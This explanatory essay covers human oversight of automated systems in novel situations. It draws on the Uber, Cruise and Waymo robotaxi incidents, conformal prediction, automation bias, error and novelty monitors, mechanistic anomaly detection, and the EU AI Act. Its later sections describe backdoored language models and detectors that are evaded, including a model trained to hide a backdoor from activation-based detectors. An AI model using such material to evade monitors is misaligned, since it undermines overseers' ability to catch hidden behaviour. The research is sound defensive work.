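The car had enough time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. At those limits, a car travelling at 44.7 mph (20 metres per second) needs about 42 metres to stop: 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at full braking. It therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which left the software 3.5 seconds to work out where she was going.

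When the software did detect an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but no alert sounded when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. The system was designed to sound an alert and slow gently in that case, even though full braking would have made the impact less severe.

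The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact, toward where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate risk assessment as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

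Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, because it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

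A person crossing away from a crosswalk was new only to Uber's software, like the fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who jaywalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

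The simulation is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, because Uber already knew which situation the software had to handle. The new jaywalking goal helps only with jaywalkers. Keeping an object's earlier positions is a more general fix, since software can predict that an object is about to enter the road without the right label for it.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a front collision labelled as a side collision

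On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators.

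The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with the two colliding. But it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

After the Nissan hit her, Cruise's software classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead and began to brake and steer. Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified object as a possible person, a much safer default than Uber's. But braking began only a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

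Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) objects in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had earlier warning signs. The car had accelerated towards the crosswalk while she was in its lane, and its sensors then recorded her standing in front of the approaching Nissan.

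The dragging resulted from mislabelling the collision, not the pedestrian. The software chose its response based on which part of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the positions it had tracked just before impact. By then the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her. A front collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision made the car pull over to the outermost lane.

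The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify this as a place to stop. The car then dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person.

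Pulling over after a minor bump makes sense because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when somebody is under the car. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means that the car has come to a stable stop, not that the risk is as low as possible. Because "side collision" was an ordinary label with an ordinary response, nothing made the software wait for a person to check it.

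Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit someone should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticized earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. He offers no direct evidence for this motive, but a car that waits does risk blocking the road.

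A much simpler check eventually stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel no longer turned in step with the others. About six seconds after the impact, the software registered this mismatch as a malfunction and began to stop the car. Otherwise, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check could not identify a trapped person, but detecting abnormal motion was enough to justify stopping. A human driver would not have needed to know exactly what had happened either. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

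Cruise's staff also underrated the event at first, classifying it as a minor collision partly because the remote staff had described it that way. They corrected the rating two hours later. Koopman writes that employees called the demand that the car keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The crash may have been as rare as those words suggest, but designers are least likely to have a specific response for rare crashes.

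By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that those who briefed regulators did not point it out. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and found no proof that anyone intended to mislead the regulators, but it did not interview them.

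California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, the collision system could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash, and Cruise had released an update. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

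### San Francisco, December 2025: more questions than staff could answer

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told state regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

The cars had a suitable rule for dark signals, which was to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well early in the blackout, but by evening their requests were overloading the remote staff. Cars waiting for an answer held up traffic. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a research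 centre on internet law, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others.

Unlike the cars in Tempe and in the Cruise crash, these cars referred uncertain cases to people. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Requests about unrelated problems, such as a fallen tree or a badly parked lorry, tend to arrive at different times, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send the same request within a few hours.

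The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it failed at the same time as the remote assistance.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

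Waymo's main technical change was to send the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Chow's reject rule supports asking remote staff for help less often during a blackout. If the penalty for a quick check is a hundredth of the penalty for a wrong decision, the car should ask unless it is more than 99% sure it can proceed safely. If a slow answer leaves the car blocking the junction and raises the penalty for asking to a tenth, the threshold falls to 90%. A threshold that Waymo chose when it had few cars and quick replies would be too cautious during such a blackout.

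Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Information about a power cut justifies more confidence in how a car interprets a dark signal, but it would not help with, say, a flood or an evacuation that also confused the whole fleet at once.

### Investigations and results in 2026

In 2026, San Francisco's elected supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologized and agreed with city officials that it relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not disclose how many cars had stalled.

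Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies. A public holiday is much easier to predict than a power cut, so a company could plan for it by adding staff or keeping cars away from crowded streets.

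In August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of the state (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). But in November the DMV ordered Waymo's cars off California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Roadworks are common, but temporary lanes and barriers can differ from one site to the next and from the car's map.

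By August Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for. A larger fleet will encounter more unusual situations, so a rising number of incidents does not by itself show that the software is getting worse.

Serious crashes appear to be uncommon. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before a pedestrian was hurt in a crash with one of its cars. Waymo's data show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation. CNN also found that Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which injury statistics would not include.

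A low overall crash rate is weak evidence that a car handles unfamiliar situations well. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves something unusual, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash on such a mile as on an ordinary one. Its overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher than if it handled unusual miles as well as ordinary ones.

The 7,000 dark signals are more direct evidence, because a dark signal is itself an unusual situation. They show that Waymo's cars could often cross such junctions, at least when the four-way-stop rule applied. But nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate without knowing how many cars stalled or had to wait for help.

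## Human oversight when the situation is new

Cruise's robotaxi had remote staff on call, but its software classified the crash as an ordinary side collision and drove off without waiting for them. Many automated systems similarly handle the cases they recognize and pass the rest to a person, an arrangement known as oversight by exception. It is often the only affordable option when a system makes thousands of decisions an hour, but it means the software determines which cases people see. If diagnostic software confidently labels a new disease as a familiar one, it does not refer the patient to a doctor who could correct the mistake.

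A partial remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases the software did not refer. Shanghai's investigators did not do this with their unflagged pneumonia patients. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a day, including ten of a new kind, and flags none of the ten. If staff check 1,000 cases at random each day, they have about a 10% chance of drawing at least one new case that day, and a 95% chance over a month. Random checks can therefore find a new disease that keeps appearing, provided the staff recognize it, but they are of little use against a single dangerous event on the road.

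### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and defer the others. Let $f(x)$ be the system's answer, $y$ the right one, and $g(x)$ equal 1 if the system answers and 0 if it defers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\, g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

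Suppose a hospital's system answers 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 16 wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its risk is 2%. With a stricter threshold, it might answer 500 scans and get two wrong, which lowers the risk to 0.4% but sends 300 more scans to radiologists. A hospital can plot risk against coverage for every threshold and choose one with an error rate and a radiologist workload it can accept.

Suppose 20 more patients arrive with a new disease. The system defers five of their scans and confidently mislabels the other 15. It has now answered 815 scans and got 31 wrong, so its risk has almost doubled, to 3.8%. But the hospital's figure is still 2%, because it was measured on old scans. Coverage hardly changes either, since radiologists receive 205 scans instead of 200, so the hospital would not notice the 15 mislabeled patients from either number.

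### What a conformal p-value guarantees

A hospital also has to decide how high a novelty score must be before the system refers a scan. Conformal p-values, the shares that conformal prediction calculates, offer a way to do this with a proven limit on false alarms. The hospital sets aside $n$ familiar scans that it did not use for training, called the calibration set, and computes their novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new scan with score $s_{\text{new}}$, the p-value is

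$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

If five of 199 calibration scans score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 6/200, or 3%. A system that flags every scan with $p$ at or below 5% would flag this one.

The guarantee holds because, if the new scan is also familiar, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it lands among the ten highest only 5% of the time. This requires every ordering of the scores to be equally likely, a condition that conformal prediction shares and *ConfHit* (2026) calls exchangeability. A new scanner can break that condition and push false alarms above 5% even when every patient has a known disease.

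The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many new things the system misses. A system that gave every scan a random score would satisfy it while flagging 5% of familiar scans and only 5% of new ones. If the score is the classifier's confidence, and the classifier is as confident about a fox as about a typical dog, the fox gets a p-value of around 50% and isn't flagged for human review.

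The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 199 scans, the false-alarm rate for one set could easily be 3% or 7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops a stronger version whose guarantee holds for the particular set in use. It also proves that conformal p-values can limit the share of flags that are false, which matters more than the false-alarm rate to the person checking the flags.

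That second guarantee requires a lot of data when new things are rare. Suppose the hospital wants to flag the ten new cases among 100,000 and allow at most a tenth of its flags to be false on average. The standard procedure then requires p-values of 0.00001 or less. With $n$ calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the hospital would need at least 99,999 scans. With fewer, the procedure may flag nothing, which satisfies the guarantee because no flag is false.

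### Five thousand alerts in one hour

Thresholds are usually set for an ordinary day. Suppose a control room normally receives 100 alerts an hour and has enough staff to clear 200. Then many systems meet the same new thing at once, and 5,000 alerts arrive in one hour. The staff clear 200 of them and 4,800 remain. From then on, 100 new alerts arrive each hour and the staff still clear 200, so the backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour:

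$$\frac{4{,}800}{200-100} = 48 \text{ hours}$$

If the staff work through the alerts in order, a new alert waits 24 hours. That delay hardly matters for a photograph of a moth, but a review that late is useless for a car stopped at a junction, as Waymo found in the 2025 blackout. Doubling the staff would still leave a backlog of 4,600 alerts, which would take more than 15 hours to clear.

Copies of the same software tend to send alerts at the same time, so a control room with twice the capacity it needs on average may still be overwhelmed. If alerts arrived independently and averaged 100 an hour, there would rarely be more than 130 in any hour. The copies can also all misclassify a new phenomenon as something familiar, and then the control room receives no alerts about it.

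Software could group similar alerts so that one person answers thousands of them with a single decision. This would clear the backlog quickly, but a wrong decision would apply to thousands of cases, including any the software had grouped by mistake. A system therefore also needs a safe default for when nobody answers.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

A person asked to review a case may still miss the problem because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

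| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one, although they used the correct ratings every day. With a new disease, the wrong suggestion is a familiar label and the doctor has no better one ready, so the doctor may be more likely to accept it.

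People also watch less closely when they expect a machine to alert them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually announced important events but missed a few. On the events it missed, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups could see the same gauges. This experiment is the closest to oversight by exception, where the system also gives no alert when it misses something new.

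People also miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures, as baggage screeners look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Frequent false alarms add to the problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. They did not measure how nurses responded, but Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested volunteers' responses to alarms in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. About 90%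 of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Someone who did this with a detector for which only one in 530 alarms is real would ignore nearly all of them.

A more sensitive detector can lead staff to investigate fewer new cases if it also raises more false alarms. If a detector flags 95% of new cases, but its false alarms lead staff to investigate only 40% of flags, they investigate 38% of the new cases. If another detector flags only 70% of new cases, but staff investigate 90% of its flags, they investigate 63%. Researchers who report only a detector's AUROC leave out how often staff investigate its flags.

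### Should a monitor catch unusual inputs or wrong answers?

Most of the detection methods in this field try to flag inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, so they would judge it by how many of those it catches. If $f(x)$ is the network's prediction and $\Omega(x)$ the right answer, their ideal monitor is

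$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting errors, because a network can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one. When researchers doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as unusual would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

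To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures, which included new categories, altered versions of known ones, and pictures manipulated to fool the network. The perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the tests with new categories, and it missed more in the other tests. Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on which target the researchers used.

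The 7% depends on how many new pictures the test contains, and these tests contained a great many. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar inputs wrong, and only ten of 100,000 inputs are new. It would make about 6,300 mistakes on familiar inputs and ten on new ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch those ten, less than 0.2% of the errors. This example supports Guérin and colleagues' argument much more strongly than their own figures do.

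But the measure counts all errors equally, so a monitor that caught every familiar mistake and missed all ten new inputs would still catch 99.8% of errors. If the ten are the first patients in an epidemic, missing them matters far more than missing ten familiar mistakes. The measure would have to weight errors by the harm they cause, which is unknown for a disease that hasn't been described yet.

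Developers also need examples of errors to measure how many a monitor catches, but they cannot collect examples of an unknown kind of error in advance. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing monitors, takes the opposite position from Guérin and colleagues. It argues that a system must at least recognize when an input is unlike its training data, because its answer is then unreliable however confident it is. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) favors the error-based view, partly because it avoids having to define which inputs count as unfamiliar.

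Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in error-based tests, which answers part of the objection. But they assume that a classifier must be wrong about anything from a new category. Doctors correctly diagnosed the first AIDS patients with familiar diseases, so a monitor that rejected only wrong answers would have accepted those diagnoses. Oversight therefore needs measures of both error detection and novelty detection, reported separately.

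They also found that a monitor can catch slightly more errors if it is fitted without the training pictures that the network gets wrong, which is useful under either view. Developers usually fit monitors to all the training data. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but these were often outliers that widened the range that the monitor treated as normal. When the researchers removed such pictures, one simple monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

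### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes of a model's output inside the model, even when the input and output appear normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber plans to replace it with a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A person who sees only the picture can't tell which case it is.

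Under ARC's plan, researchers would first find an explanation of why the model predicts the diamond in cases known to be honest, then test whether that explanation still accounts for each new prediction. ARC points out that a model can process an ordinary input abnormally and an unusual input normally. The method can therefore miss new things when the model processes them normally, as when a classifier calls a fox a dog using exactly the features it uses for dogs.

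ARC did not have a precise definition of "explanation", so other researchers tried simpler statistical tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes tests of this kind at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers trained each of two language models to answer correctly when a question came with one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it came with one of 16 names like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy "Alice" questions and then had to spot "Bob" behaviour on harder questions with names they had not seen.

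The table gives the AUROC for four tasks, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96% | 97% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Judging sentiment | 49% | 53% |

Detection worked well for arithmetic, but no method worked on every task with both models. On city populations and sentiment, Llama had clearly learned the faulty behaviour, yet the detectors did little better than guessing. The population task is a harsh test because nearly all the correct "Alice" answers changed from "true" to "false" between the easy and hard questions, but the sentiment task did not have this problem.

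The best detectors that judged one question at a time averaged 85% for Mistral and 76% for Llama. They did about as well when the correct and faulty rules led to the same answer, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. They may have been detecting names, however, since detection had been much easier on several tasks with only one name of each kind.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods based on the causes of an answer did not consistently beat methods that only compare a model's internal values with normal ones. After poor results with Llama, the group wrote in *MAD research update 2* that it was "deprioritising work on MAD for the time being".

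Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had better results with a different test. They make many slightly altered copies of a network by nudging its weights. On each copy $w$, they measure the loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less sure of an answer. They do this for $n$ trusted examples $z_i$ and for the input $x$ under examination, using the network's own answer $\hat y$ as its label. The score is the average correlation between the two:

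$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

Suppose the network recognizes airplanes by their wings. A small change to the network that damages its wing detection raises the loss on every ordinary airplane picture, so the losses on those pictures rise and fall together. If the network labels a picture "airplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to respond to, the loss on that picture has a low correlation with the others.

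The main test was detecting such planted behaviours, called backdoors. With one backdoor, a language model answered normally unless the user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The new method detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 76% for the best older method and 55% for Mahalanobis distance. It also worked on a model trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal values.

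For image networks, the researchers used a score that combines the reduction in successful attacks with any loss of ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their method averaged 0.93, and the next best method averaged 0.83. These scores are probably too high for all the detectors, because the researchers chose each threshold afterwards to give the best score. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the new method's score fell to 0.63.

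The method is also slow, since it needs many runs of the network, and it requires examples whose internal causes people already trust. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and then using their method to confirm what it flags. They also offer some early evidence that the method can recognize new things. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network images of house numbers, the images formed clusters separate from those of the familiar pictures.

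Two other papers from 2026 compare a model with different baselines for normal behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the first one's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then flags prompts on which the two differ. This works only if the ordinary prompts do not trigger the hidden behaviour, since the second model would otherwise learn it too. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for abrupt changes between one layer of the network and the next, so it needs no second model.

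*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that gives people a larger role. It compares groups of AI agents' actions, such as the same model's work on several benchmarks, and shows reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group. Nobody has to list the kinds of misbehaviour beforehand, but the comparison won't reveal misbehaviour that is equally common in every group.

ARC is still far from its original goal. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner" at ARC.

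### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
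- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The first duty is the most relevant to new situations. The right to override an output helps only if someone has a reason to doubt it, and a confident, familiar label provides no such reason. Article 14 sets no minimum share of anomalies that overseers must catch and no maximum number of alerts per person. A supplier could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and its customers could still miss every new case. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had full authority to reject the suggestions.

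Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the law's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

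Lawmakers said the delay was partly due to late technical standards. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine what oversight means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
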